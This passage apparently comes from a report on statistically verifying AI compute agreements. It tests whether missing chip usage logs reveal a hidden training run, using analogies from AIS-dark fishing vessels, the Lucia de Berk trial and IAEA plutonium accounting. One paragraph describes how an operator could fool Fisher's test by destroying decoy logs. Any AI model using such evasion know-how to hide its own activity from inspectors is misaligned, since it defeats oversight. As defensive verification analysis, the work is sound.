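The ship-tracking study classified a remaining gap as deliberate if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. Poor reception is unlikely to explain why such a strong signal would disappear for half a day.

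This left 55,368 suspected cases of disabling, and more than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. The gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' activity, depending on how much of the very long gaps the researchers counted. The upper estimate amounts to more than 4.9 million hours.

Busy fishing grounds will have more tracking gaps than empty ones, so Welch and colleagues compared where vessels stopped transmitting with where they fished. The best predictor of vessels disabling their tracking was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships, which can take a catch from fishing vessels at sea. Disabling was also twice as likely as fishing to occur in or beside waters with disputed boundaries. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, stopped transmitting nine times next to Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it, and it faced charges of fishing illegally in those waters.

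But crews also have lawful reasons to disable AIS, such as hiding from pirates or keeping a good fishing ground secret. One cluster of gaps was near Alaska, where US authorities can still follow the vessels through a separate government system. Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, an interview with one of the study's authors, explains that switching AIS off is generally not illegal in itself. An AI operator might likewise delete logs to protect trade secrets, so showing that it deleted them deliberately would not prove that it ran a forbidden job.

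### How reliable the classification is

Welch and colleagues tested their rule on gaps that the satellite company exactEarth had labeled as intentional or unintentional. Of the gaps the rule flagged, 86% were intentional. The rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of the unintentional gaps.

They also report an F0.5 score of 0.739, which combines the rule's precision (the 86%) with its recall, the share of intentional gaps that it found. This score gives precision more weight:

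F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Solving for recall gives about 47%, so the rule missed roughly half of the intentional gaps. If the labels were right and the test gaps were typical, the true amount of disabling could exceed the study's total.

The rule flags 47% of intentional gaps and 3.72% of the others, so a flag is about 13 times as likely when the gap is intentional. The chance that a flagged gap is intentional also depends on how common disabling is. The published figures imply that about a third of all the test gaps were intentional, as were 86% of the flagged ones. If only one gap in a hundred were intentional and the rule's flagging rates stayed the same, about 11% of flagged gaps would be intentional.

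Later work suggests that most missing AIS data has innocent causes in at least one region. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2024), in *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, attribute only 11–16% of the hidden activity there to intentional disabling and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage.

Global Fishing Watch, which tracks fishing worldwide, still uses the 2022 rules, according to its *Data Caveats*. Its estimates of reception quality still come from 2017–2019, so they may not match the satellites now in orbit. In 2026 it released 11 risk indicators for illegal fishing. Its *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* lists suspected disabling separately from unexplained gaps of more than six hours. Its *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* (2026) states that the indicators "are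 not evidence of wrongdoing" and should help authorities decide which vessels to inspect.

Looking for repeated gaps can narrow the search further. *Now you see them*, a news article from Florida International University, describes a study of more than 3,600 suspected disabling events off West Africa over three years. Eleven ships accounted for 73% of the "dark journeys", but the article doesn't make clear whether that means 73% of all 3,600 or only of the 1,058 by ships registered under flags of convenience. The researchers recommend boarding the worst repeat offenders instead of every vessel that goes silent.

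None of these methods can find a vessel that never broadcasts. The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2024) reports satellite research that found about three-quarters of fishing activity does not appear on AIS. Tests on missing logs likewise cannot detect unregistered chips.

### A likelihood ratio for missing logs

The argument carries over to chips because an operator trying to hide part of a job from a past month has a strong reason to choose the chips that ran it, while there is no obvious reason for benign failures to be concentrated among those chips.

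The site in the earlier example has 16,384 chips, and its operator owes one log per chip for the same 90 days. In the first month, 4,096 of the chips worked on one large job, which the inspector chose to examine before seeing any losses. Fifty logs are missing across the site. At the assumed loss rate of 1% per chip-year, the expected number is 40.4, and an honest operator would lose 50 or more in about 8% of quarters, so the total is unremarkable. But 28 of the 50 missing logs come from the chips that worked on the large job, which make up only a quarter of the site and should have accounted for about 12.5.

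A likelihood ratio measures how strongly this pattern favors concealment:

likelihood ratio = P(pattern, if the operator hid logs) / P(pattern, if all losses were benign)

If all 50 losses were benign and independent, the chance that exactly 28 would fall in the active group is about 1 in 470,000. If the operator instead hid 20 of the active group's logs and the other 30 losses were benign, exactly eight of those 30 would have to fall in the group, which has a probability of about 16%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 75,000 in favor of hiding.

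An inspector who had put the odds of such concealment at 1 to 1,000 should now put them at about 75 to 1. This somewhat overstates the case because it assumes 20 hidden logs, which is close to the number that best fits the data. The other 12,288 chips lost 22 logs, which suggests that about seven of the active group's losses were benign and 21 are unexplained. An inspector who did not know how many logs an operator would hide should average over a range of possible numbers, which would give a lower ratio.

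### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value without requiring any assumption about how many logs the operator hid. It starts from a two-by-two table.

| | Log missing | Log present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in the job | 28 | 4,068 | 4,096 |
| Not active in the job | 22 | 12,266 | 12,288 |
| Total | 50 | 16,334 | 16,384 |

The test takes the totals as given. If the missing logs are a random selection from the whole site, the probability that exactly *x* of them belong to the active group is

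P(x) = C(4,096, x) × C(12,288, 50 − x) / C(16,384, 50)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Summing P(x) from x = 28 to x = 50 gives a p-value of 0.00028%, or about 1 in 360,000. Of the 50 missing logs, 23 in the active group would have been enough for a p-value below 0.1%.

The formula does not include the benign loss rate, so an operator gains nothing here by persuading the inspector to accept 2% per chip-year instead of 1%. A higher rate for the whole site does not explain why one group lost more than its share.

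Fisher's test is also more sensitive than a count of all missing logs. If the operator hid 20 logs from the active group, the site-wide alarm, set at 62 missing logs, would go off about 42% of the time. An alarm based on Fisher's test, with the same 0.1% false-alarm limit, would go off about 90% of the time.

An operator who knew about the test could disguise the pattern by destroying three logs from other chips for every log hidden in the group. Hiding 20 logs would then mean destroying 80 in total, and benign losses would bring the number missing across the site to about 120. The site-wide test would almost certainly detect that, so each test can catch hidden logs that the other misses.

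Twenty missing logs could not hide the whole job, because more than 4,000 other chips would still hold evidence of it. The missing logs might hide different work on those 20 chips, which had a total of 600 chip-days during the job, about a sixth of what a GPT-3-sized run needs by Shavit's figures. To hide a run that used all 4,096 chips, the operator would have to destroy thousands of logs, which the inspector would notice without Fisher's test. The test is therefore most useful for detecting small concealments, or for agreements that restrict small experiments as well as large training runs.

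### If active chips fail more often

The p-value is calculated as if active and inactive chips were equally likely to lose their logs. Active chips run hotter and under heavier load, so they may fail more often. Workload would then be a confounder, a factor linked to both whether a chip was active and its risk of losing logs.

If active chips lose logs at *r* times the rate of the others, their expected share of the losses is *r* / (*r* + 3), because there are three other chips for each active one. The next table repeats the calculations for different values of *r*.

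| Active chips' loss rate compared with others | Expected losses in the group | Chance of 28 or more | Likelihood ratio for 20 hidden logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 12.5 | 1 in 360,000 | about 75,000 |
| 1.5 times | 16.7 | 0.08% | about 230 |
| 2 times | 20 | 1.6% | about 6 |
| 3 times | 25 | 24% | about 0.07 |

Doubling the rate weakens the evidence from overwhelming to just strong enough to justify asking questions. An inspector who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 on concealment would still think it very unlikely. Tripling the rate removes the evidence for concealment, and the pattern then counts against the operator having hidden as many as 20 logs.

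*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives good reason to think that heavy work can cause failures. On Kalos, one of two clusters it describes that were used to develop language models, training models with 7 billion parameters tended to overheat the GPUs, which could cause memory errors and NVLink faults. The software left the GPUs idle for very little time, and the server room became about 5°C warmer during these jobs. Most of the jobs ran in July 2023, then the hottest month on record, so the weather may also have contributed. The failures became much less frequent after staff improved the cooling.

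The same study found no GPU or NVLink failures in jobs that evaluated models on Kalos, and suggests that shorter jobs put less stress on the hardware. However, short jobs would have few failures even if their hourly failure rate were the same as that of longer jobs. The study does not give a failure rate for busy chips relative to idle ones.

The failure rates of Meta's two research clusters differed nearly threefold, and Kokolis and colleagues thought workload might explain the difference. This roughly indicates how large the effect of workload might be. If workload explained the whole difference, and if log losses followed hardware failures, the 28 missing logs would be unremarkable. Both conditions are doubtful, but an inspector could not rule out a twofold or threefold effect from the published evidence.

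Active chips may also lose more logs without failing more often. A chip that crashes while writing an entry can lose that entry, as on Titan, and a busy chip writes more entries. Jobs can also share a faulty logging service. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports many connection and network errors in the external services that training jobs used for logging and monitoring. If all the chips in one job sent their usage logs through the same service, a fault in it would produce the same suspicious concentration of losses.

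### Comparing chips of similar age and load

One remedy is to compare active chips only with other chips of similar age and load. The Mantel–Haenszel test divides the chips into such groups, called strata. It then works like the log-rank test used earlier for Titan, with strata in place of ages. It adds up the missing logs expected from active chips in each stratum and compares the total with the number found.

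The totals in the next table match the earlier example, but the division into strata is invented. Load means the chip's average load over the whole quarter.

| Stratum | Chips | Active chips | Missing logs | Expected from active chips | Found from active chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, heavy load | 4,096 | 2,560 | 24 | 15.0 | 19 |
| New, light load | 4,096 | 256 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Older, heavy load | 2,048 | 1,024 | 10 | 5.0 | 7 |
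| Older, light load | 6,144 | 256 | 8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total | 16,384 | 4,096 | 50 | 20.8 | 28 |

The expected number rises from 12.5 to 20.8, because most of the active chips are in the strata with the highest loss rates. The variance, calculated with the formula given for the log-rank test and added over the four strata, is 8.9, which gives a standard deviation of 2.98. After the usual correction of 0.5 for whole-number counts, the excess is

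(28 − 20.8 − 0.5) / 2.98 = 2.24 standard deviations

The p-value is about 1.3%. Across the site, active chips lost logs 3.8 times as often as the others, but only about 2.3 times as often after allowing for age and load. This might justify an inspection, but not an accusation.

Broad strata can solve only part of the problem, since chips under "heavy load" may still differ a lot in temperature. An inspector could instead group chips by their predicted risk of failure. *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022) describes machine-learning models that make such predictions. The inspector would need to train the model on data from other sites, so that concealed losses at the inspected site did not affect its predictions.

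No adjustment is possible if the job used every heavily loaded chip at the site. Each stratum would then contain only active or only inactive chips, so the two groups could not be compared within it.

### Shuffling whole servers

Chips on one job often share servers, racks and power supplies, so a few grouped failures can also make losses look concentrated. A permutation test can allow for this by keeping the missing logs where they are and randomly changing which servers count as active.

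Suppose the job used 512 of the site's 2,048 eight-chip servers. The inspector's computer picks 512 servers at random, counts their missing logs, and repeats this many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these random selections with at least 28 missing logs. Because the computer picks whole servers, eight logs lost together on one server are always selected or left out together.

If the 28 missing logs in the active group included all 16 logs from two servers, and all the other losses at the site were on separate servers, the p-value would be about 0.7%. Fisher's test gives 1 in 360,000 because it treats those two server failures as 16 independent losses.

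If faults can affect a whole rack, the inspector should shuffle labels between whole racks instead. Position can affect a chip's lifetime, as it did on Titan, so the inspector could shuffle labels only between racks with similar cooling, or between servers at the same height.

Keeping larger units together makes the test fairer but leaves fewer possible arrangements. If the site had four halls with 4,096 chips each and the job filled one of them, there would be only four ways to choose the active hall, so the p-value could never be lower than 25%, however many logs were missing from that hall.

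### Other heavy jobs and the dates of the losses

Another heavy job at the same site can show whether load explains the losses. Suppose a second job used 4,096 other chips of the same age, as intensively and for as long. If load were the cause, the two groups of chips should have lost similar numbers of logs.

| Logs missing from the first job | Logs missing from the second job | Chance of so many from the first |
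|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 8 | 0.06% |

If the second job lost 14 logs, load probably explains much of the first job's excess, but if it lost only 8, the operator needs a different explanation. The inspector should choose the comparison job by its size and load, without looking at its losses, and check that the operator was not hiding logs from that job too.

The dates on which logs disappeared provide separate evidence. Extra losses caused by heat during a job should occur mostly while the job is running, although some damaged chips may fail later. An operator who deletes logs to mislead an inspector might instead do so after the job, perhaps on learning of an inspection.

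Suppose 19 of the 28 losses in the active group occurred in the last month of the quarter, long after the job had ended, compared with seven of the 22 losses among the other chips. Fisher's test on these dates gives a p-value of 1.2%. The comparison matters because failure rates change over time across the whole site, and a late surge among the active chips means much less if the other chips had one too. In early summer 2024, Kokolis and colleagues saw a few servers with faulty network links temporarily raise the failure rate of both Meta clusters.

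Inspectors would need to know when each log was lost, not just when the operator reported the loss. Each chip could send inspectors a short signed message every day confirming that it still held its earlier logs. The last such message would give the earliest possible date for the loss.

### Knowing which chips were active

The method depends on knowing which chips worked on a job, even when their usage logs are missing. Several other records could help identify those chips, though none is sufficient alone.

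| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Which servers the operator assigned to the job, and when | The operator controls it and may leave out a secret job |
| Power readings | Whether a server or rack was working hard | They do not identify the job, and a rack meter cannot single out one chip |
| Network traffic | Which servers exchanged data during the job | It may not distinguish chips in the same server |
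| Logs from neighboring chips | What the rest of the server was doing | The missing chip may have done something else |

Scheduler records are the easiest to use but also the easiest to falsify. An operator could send the inspector a hash of them every day, so that the operator couldn't rewrite them undetected after learning which job the inspector wanted to examine. Power and network readings from equipment the inspector trusts could then confirm that the listed servers were busy and exchanging data, and reveal any busy servers missing from the scheduler records.

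Welch and colleagues describe a similar independent record from a fishing vessel that switched off its own AIS transmitter but left one broadcasting on its fishing gear. The second signal showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship, and the vessel's flag state confirmed that it had transferred its catch. Both ships had permission to do this, so the record showed what happened during the gap but was not evidence of a violation.

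The inspector should classify every chip from the same records. If the inspector relied on usage logs where they survived and on the operator's claims for the other chips, most errors would involve chips with missing logs. The operator could then weaken the evidence just by claiming that those chips had been idle.

Suppose the inspector cannot confirm that eight of the 28 chips were active. If all eight belong in the other group, only 20 of the 50 missing logs come from active chips, and the p-value rises from 1 in 360,000 to about 1.4%. The inspector should report both figures, because the strength of the evidence depends on how those eight chips are classified.

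## The Lucia de Berk trial: how a test for concentrated losses can mislead

Fisher's exact test can show that missing logs are concentrated among the chips that ran one job. Essentially the same calculation helped convict Lucia de Berk, an innocent nurse, of murder. In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders of patients. An appeal court raised the number of murders to seven in 2004. Judges at a retrial acquitted her in 2010.

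*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, points out that investigators in such cases have to establish whether anyone killed the patients at all, as well as who did it. In most murder trials, everyone agrees that a murder took place. An inspector with a cluster of missing logs also has to establish whether anyone caused the loss deliberately, as well as who did it.

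### The figure of 1 in 342 million

After a child in de Berk's care died suddenly, hospital officials looked for earlier deaths and resuscitations that had happened while she was on duty. The court then asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, whether chance could explain her presence at so many of these "incidents". His data covered three wards in two hospitals, the Juliana Children's Hospital and the Red Cross Hospital. The counts below come from *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010).

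| | Juliana | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Expected in her shifts | 1.1 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least as many | 1 in 9 million | 1.4% | 7.2% |

Elffers assumed that every shift carried the same risk and that incidents were independent. He multiplied the probability for the Juliana ward by 27, the number of nurses there, because de Berk's record on that ward had made her a suspect. This gave about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the results for the three wards and got 1 in 342 million.

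According to *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021), Elffers told the court that his figure did not prove murder, and he suggested other explanations, such as harder shifts. The appeal judges wrote that no statistical calculation had played a part in their verdict. But they required convincing medical proof of only one or two murders, and accepted the others largely because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts seemed too improbable to be a coincidence. The case collapsed when new tests undermined the toxicological evidence about the child whose death had started the investigation.

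### Data collected after suspicion had arisen

Hospital staff compiled the Juliana figures when some of them already believed de Berk was a killer. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong report that the staff had no formal definition of an incident and relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew what investigators were looking for. Incidents outside her shifts were easy to forget or leave out.

A few omissions would have changed the probability greatly. The next table gives their recalculation of the Juliana probability, before multiplying by 27, assuming staff overlooked incidents in the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work.

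| Overlooked incidents | Chance of 8 or more in her shifts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 |

An inspector could make the same mistake by checking every chip in a suspicious job but accepting the operator's summary for the rest of the site. In the earlier example, 28 of 50 missing logs came from one job, which gave a p-value of 1 in 360,000. If the inspector had overlooked another 22 missing logs among the site's other chips, the true p-value would be about 0.6%. The inspector should therefore use the same procedure to count missing logs across the whole site before comparing groups.

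### Labels applied by people who knew who was on duty

Gill, Fenton and Lagnado report that several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. Hospital staff had also attributed to her an incident that happened while she was on vacation. When investigators discovered this, they stopped counting it as an incident.

Green and colleagues show that a small bias can create a case against a nurse. In their example, a nurse works 15 of 45 shifts, and 10 of 16 suspicious deaths occur during them. The p-value is 1.7%, but it rises to 38% after adjusting for her working most of the mornings, when more patients die. If knowing her schedule leads the assessors to label two more deaths in her shifts suspicious and two fewer in the others, the p-value falls to 3.1% with the adjustment for mornings and 0.07% without it.

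The danger for log inspection is that suspicion of a job can influence which losses inspectors accept as innocent. Suppose an honest operator is missing 120 logs, and 30 of them come from a job that used a quarter of the chips, so the job has exactly its expected share. Inspectors who don't know which chips ran the job might find a third of the losses in each group unexplained, or 10 from the job and 30 from elsewhere. But inspectors who suspect the job might reject 18 of the 30 explanations for its chips and only 18 of the 90 for the others. Half of the unexplained losses would then come from a quarter of the chips, with a p-value of about 0.1%, even though the operator had hidden nothing.

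### Multiplying p-values

A product of p-values gets smaller with every test, even when nothing is wrong, so it is not a p-value. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, point out that under Elffers' method, a nurse would look guilty just for having worked on many wards.

The same would happen to an operator with many data centers. If ten sites each had a p-value of 50%, which is entirely ordinary, their product would be about 1 in 1,000. One valid way to combine independent p-values is Fisher's method, which compares the product with the products that chance alone would generate. For *m* tests whose p-values have the product *P*, the combined p-value is

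P × [1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(m − 1)/(m − 1)!], where L = −ln P

Fisher's method gives 84% for the ten ordinary sites and about 1 in 1.6 million for Elffers' three results. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado state that it would have given 1 in 1,000, but that does not follow from Elffers' figures. If only the multiplication had been corrected, the probability would still have been small enough to impress a court.

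### Differences between nurses and between wards

Elffers' model treated nurses as interchangeable. But a conscientious nurse may notice an emergency sooner, so it is recorded on her shift instead of the next one. Nurses also differ in how readily they call a doctor, and an incident begins with that call.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let each nurse have her own incident rate. They pooled the three wards, where de Berk worked 201 of the 1,734 shifts and had 14 of the 27 incidents. At the average rate, a nurse would have 3.1 incidents in 201 shifts. The chance of 14 or more depends on how much nurses' rates vary. The last row below is their result, and the other two use the same type of model with less variation between nurses.

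| Variation in nurses' true rates | Chance of 14 or more incidents |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 180,000 |
| Standard deviation half the average | 1 in 720 |
| Standard deviation equal to the average | 1 in 49 |

The paper calls this variation modest, but it is considerable. If you picked two nurses at random, one would have at least twice the other's incident rate two-thirds of the time. The paper has no data on how much nurses really vary, so 1 in 49 shows how sensitive the original figure was to this variation, but it doesn't tell us the correct figure.

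Incident rates also differ between wards. Meester and colleagues discarded the Juliana data and tested only the two Red Cross wards, where de Berk had six of 19 incidents. Treating the two wards as one gives a probability of about 0.4% that she would have so many by chance. Allowing for the higher incident rate on ward 42, where she mostly worked, raises this to 2.2%.

Data centers could differ just as much, as Meta's two research clusters did. Record-keeping could add to the difference, since a site that checks its logs every day will find losses that a less careful site misses. An inspector who compares each site with the overall average will tend to accuse the most diligent operators along with the least reliable ones.

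### The range of corrected figures

| Calculation | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Elffers | 1 in 342 million | Equal risk in every shift; p-values multiplied |
| All wards pooled | 1 in 3.8 million | Equal risk in every shift; no allowance for choosing de Berk because of her record |
| Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million | Elffers' three results, correctly combined |
| Red Cross wards, pooled | 0.4% | Equal risk on both wards; Juliana data excluded |
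| Red Cross wards, separate | 2.2% | Different risk on each ward; Juliana data excluded |
| All wards, nurses vary | 1 in 49 (2.1%) | Large differences between nurses |

Green and colleagues say the chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong gave 1 in 9 in an early version of their paper, using revised data, but abandoned that figure because the revision had also removed incidents for which the court did not hold de Berk responsible, which made no statistical sense. All the figures in the table use Elffers' counts, apart from a small correction to de Berk's shifts on ward 41, so none of them corrects for the biased data collection.

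The spread comes mainly from assumptions that the shift table cannot test. An inspector should therefore report the p-value under several plausible assumptions. If it is 1 in a million under one model and 1 in 50 under another, that disagreement matters more than either number.

### Searching for the worst period

Elffers multiplied his probability by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because he was testing de Berk on the same data that had made her a suspect. Meester and colleagues object that this number was arbitrary. He could equally have counted every nurse in the hospital or in the Netherlands, since a similar cluster anywhere would have led to a similar investigation. Elffers also assumed that the ward had an unusual number of incidents, but two years earlier, when the ward had a different name, there were even more.

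An inspector who looks through a year of records and tests the worst week is making the same kind of choice. Suppose a site loses an average of one log a week to independent, benign causes. In one particular week, the chance of five or more losses is 0.37%. The chance that this happens in at least one of 52 weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.0037)^52 = 17%

Even this is too low if the inspector can move the start of the week to capture as many losses as possible. A scan statistic is the largest number of events in any window of a fixed length as the window slides along the record. The last row below comes from standard approximations to its distribution.

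| What the inspector tests | Chance of 5 or more losses | Alarm level for a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One week chosen in advance | 0.37% | 6 |
| The worst of 52 calendar weeks | 17% | 8 |
| The worst seven days, starting at any moment | 47% | 9 |

When loss rates vary or failures come in groups, simulation is easier than a formula. A computer simulates thousands of years of benign losses, with realistic server and rack failures, and records the worst window in each year. The p-value is the share of simulated years whose worst window is at least as bad as the one in the real logs. The simulation must include every choice the inspector could have made, such as different window lengths or groups of chips.

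Meester and colleagues did something similar for the Red Cross wards. They simulated 11 nurses with equal numbers of shifts and recorded how far the unluckiest nurse's incident rate exceeded her colleagues'. This excess was at least as large as de Berk's in 12% of simulations, or in 4% when they assumed a higher incident rate.

A strong result can remain significant after this correction. If the inspector had examined 200 jobs and picked the one with 28 missing logs because it was the worst, instead of choosing it in advance, the corrected p-value would be at most 200 / 360,000, or 1 in 1,800.

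Another remedy is to treat the first cluster only as a reason to investigate, then test data that played no part in raising the suspicion. Meester and colleagues did this by leaving out the Juliana figures. This works less well against an operator who hid a single training run, because the discarded period may be the only one that contains evidence of it. The inspector can still use physical evidence from that period, and a statistical test that corrects for having searched for a cluster.

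### A p-value is not the probability of innocence

The trial court described Elffers' figure as the probability that a nurse "coincidentally" experiences so many incidents. This could mean the probability of so many incidents if only chance was at work, which is what he had calculated, or the probability that chance was the explanation. Confusing the two is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Meester and colleagues consider the written judgment ambiguous, but say the appeal court clearly made this mistake when two of them testified.

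Bayes' rule shows how to get from one probability to the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is defined as it was earlier for missing logs, but here it compares guilt with innocence.

Suppose an inspector's test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a 90% chance of detecting a given amount of concealment. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 900. The next table applies this test to a million quarterly inspections under two assumed rates of concealment.

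| | 1 operator in 10 conceals | 1 operator in 10,000 conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters with concealment | 100,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 90,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 99% | 8% |

The first column might suit an operator accused by a credible whistleblower, and the second a routine inspection. An alarm with the same p-value is nearly conclusive in the first case and probably false in the second.

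The table assumes that independent losses are the only innocent explanation. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado use an invented nurse case to show the effect of adding a second one. They put the prior probability that a nurse is a serial killer at one in a million. After a cluster of deaths, the probability rises to only 0.9%, because an unnoticed change in the hospital is a much more likely cause. Strong direct evidence of one murder then raises it to nearly 90%, while a search that finds no such evidence brings it close to zero.

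An unnoticed firmware bug could have the same effect on log inspections. If 1% of honest quarters had a hidden common cause, and half of those quarters set off the alarm, the chance that an alarm was true would fall from 8% to 1.5% in routine inspections. With the higher prior, it would fall only from 99% to 94%.

It is hard to choose the numbers for Bayes' rule. Aart de Vos, a Dutch econometrician, applied it to de Berk with a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 100,000. He combined the incidents with toxicology, her diary and her refusal to confess, and found a probability of guilt of about 90%, which he considered too low for a conviction. With a prior of 1 in a million, the same evidence would have given 47%. Meester and colleagues object that de Vos could hardly justify any of his numbers. Nobody knows how often AI operators would hide logs either, so an inspector should show the result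 for a range of priors rather than present one posterior probability as fact.

### What a well-designed test can still contribute

Green and colleagues think a cluster can be strong evidence when other evidence supports it. They contrast the American nurse Jane Bolding with the English doctor Harold Shipman. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of so many cardiac arrests occurring among Bolding's patients by chance was about 1 in 100 trillion, but the judge acquitted her because little else connected her to a crime. The high death rate among Shipman's patients also attracted attention, but a first police inquiry found too little evidence to charge him. Investigators later discovered altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal doses of sedatives. Statisticians have since argued that monitoring his patients' death rates could have exposed him years earlier.

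Meester and colleagues criticized the de Berk calculation but thought the cluster at the Juliana hospital justified further investigation. They also wrote that the 2.2% from the Red Cross wards "still leaves one uneasy". A cluster of missing logs could likewise justify opening server racks and testing chips that the operator says are dead.

Green and colleagues' recommendations for criminal investigations carry over to such an inquiry with little change:

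- **Keep examiners blind.** A lead investigator who knows the whole case should pass evidence to specialists who don't. The technician who decides whether a chip really failed should not know which job it ran.
- **Use independent experts.** Hospital managers had reasons to blame a nurse instead of their own decisions. A chip maker may likewise prefer to blame an operator for losses that its firmware caused, so a panel that is independent of both should list the possible explanations.
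- **Measure other causes.** Investigators should estimate the effect of factors such as shift patterns, or the age and load of chips, before attributing a cluster to misconduct.
- **Report the size of the effect.** A p-value does not show how much is missing, and a tiny one can come from a concealment too small to hide a large training run.
- **Consult professional statisticians.** They should explain what a p-value means whenever they present one, since judges, lawyers and journalists often misread it. Diplomats deciding whether another state has broken an agreement would probably need the same help.

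## Nuclear material accounting: repeated tests, small losses and what follows an alarm

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working model for an inspector who must act on a statistical shortfall. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have not diverted plutonium or uranium from civilian plants to weapons. At plants that process these materials in bulk, the quantities almost never add up exactly.

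### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as the difference between the stock that a plant's records imply and the stock that its operator finds by measurement:

MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

Here P_B is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and P_E is the stock at the end. A positive MUF means that material seems to be missing, and a negative one means an apparent gain.

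Measurement errors make MUF differ from zero even when nobody has taken anything. The operator combines the uncertainties of all the measurements into one standard deviation, σ_MUF. Inspectors usually reject the null hypothesis that the true MUF is zero when the observed MUF is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. The IAEA gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate.

The benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear weapon. For plutonium it is 8 kg. A loss of 8 kg is harder to detect at a plant that handles more plutonium, because the errors grow with the amount. At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1%. The table applies that figure to a one-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate.

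| Plutonium handled in the period | σ_MUF | Alarm level | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 95% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 9.3 kg | 37% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 18.6 kg | 9% |
| 1,500 kg | 15 kg | 34.9 kg | 4% |

The last row is realistic. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) mentions a daily throughput of about 50 kg, or 1,500 kg a month. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for cases where an operator takes material and relies on measurement error to mask the loss. An operator who deletes logs and blames failed chips is doing much the same thing.

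Inspectors therefore supplement MUF by re-measuring a random sample of the items in the operator's records. The IAEA commonly sets the sample size to give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a given diversion. The real chance can be lower, because a measurement may not reveal that an item is missing material.

### Two shortfalls at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). Dawn reports that this is enough for 25 nuclear bombs and that the plant extracted 6,890 kg in total. The shortfall was therefore about 3%.

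The problem had come to light years earlier. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the plant's liquid waste. In 1998 the IAEA told Japan that its measurements differed from the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000, the operator improved how it measured the plutonium going into the waste tanks. The IAEA said in 2003 that it remained confident nobody had diverted any plutonium.

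Two months after the announcement, the government cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the rest, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The government reached that figure about five years after the first reported differences, and it was still more than seven significant quantities. A constant measurement bias of 0.9% would produce a 59 kg gap in 6.9 tons, but that does not prove bias was the cause.

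The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) describes an earlier dispute, in which a campaign group wanted a fuel plant at Tokai shut because 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that officials then confirmed the material had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. A spokesman for the plant's operator said it had never expected so much to get stuck there.

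A statistical alarm would have been justified in both cases, although apparently no material had been stolen. Progress came from sampling tanks, checking arithmetic and looking inside equipment.

### Counting chips and measuring plutonium

The IAEA treats countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, differently from powders and liquids. For countable items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and a nonzero MUF indicates a problem that inspectors should investigate, such as an accounting mistake. Chips are also countable, so if the registry lists 16,384 chips and the inspector finds 16,380, measurement error cannot explain the missing four.

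Missing logs need an account separate from the one for chips, with a baseline above zero, because a chip can be present while its log is gone. The uncertainty in that account comes from hardware failure, which differs from measurement error in ways that matter to an inspector.

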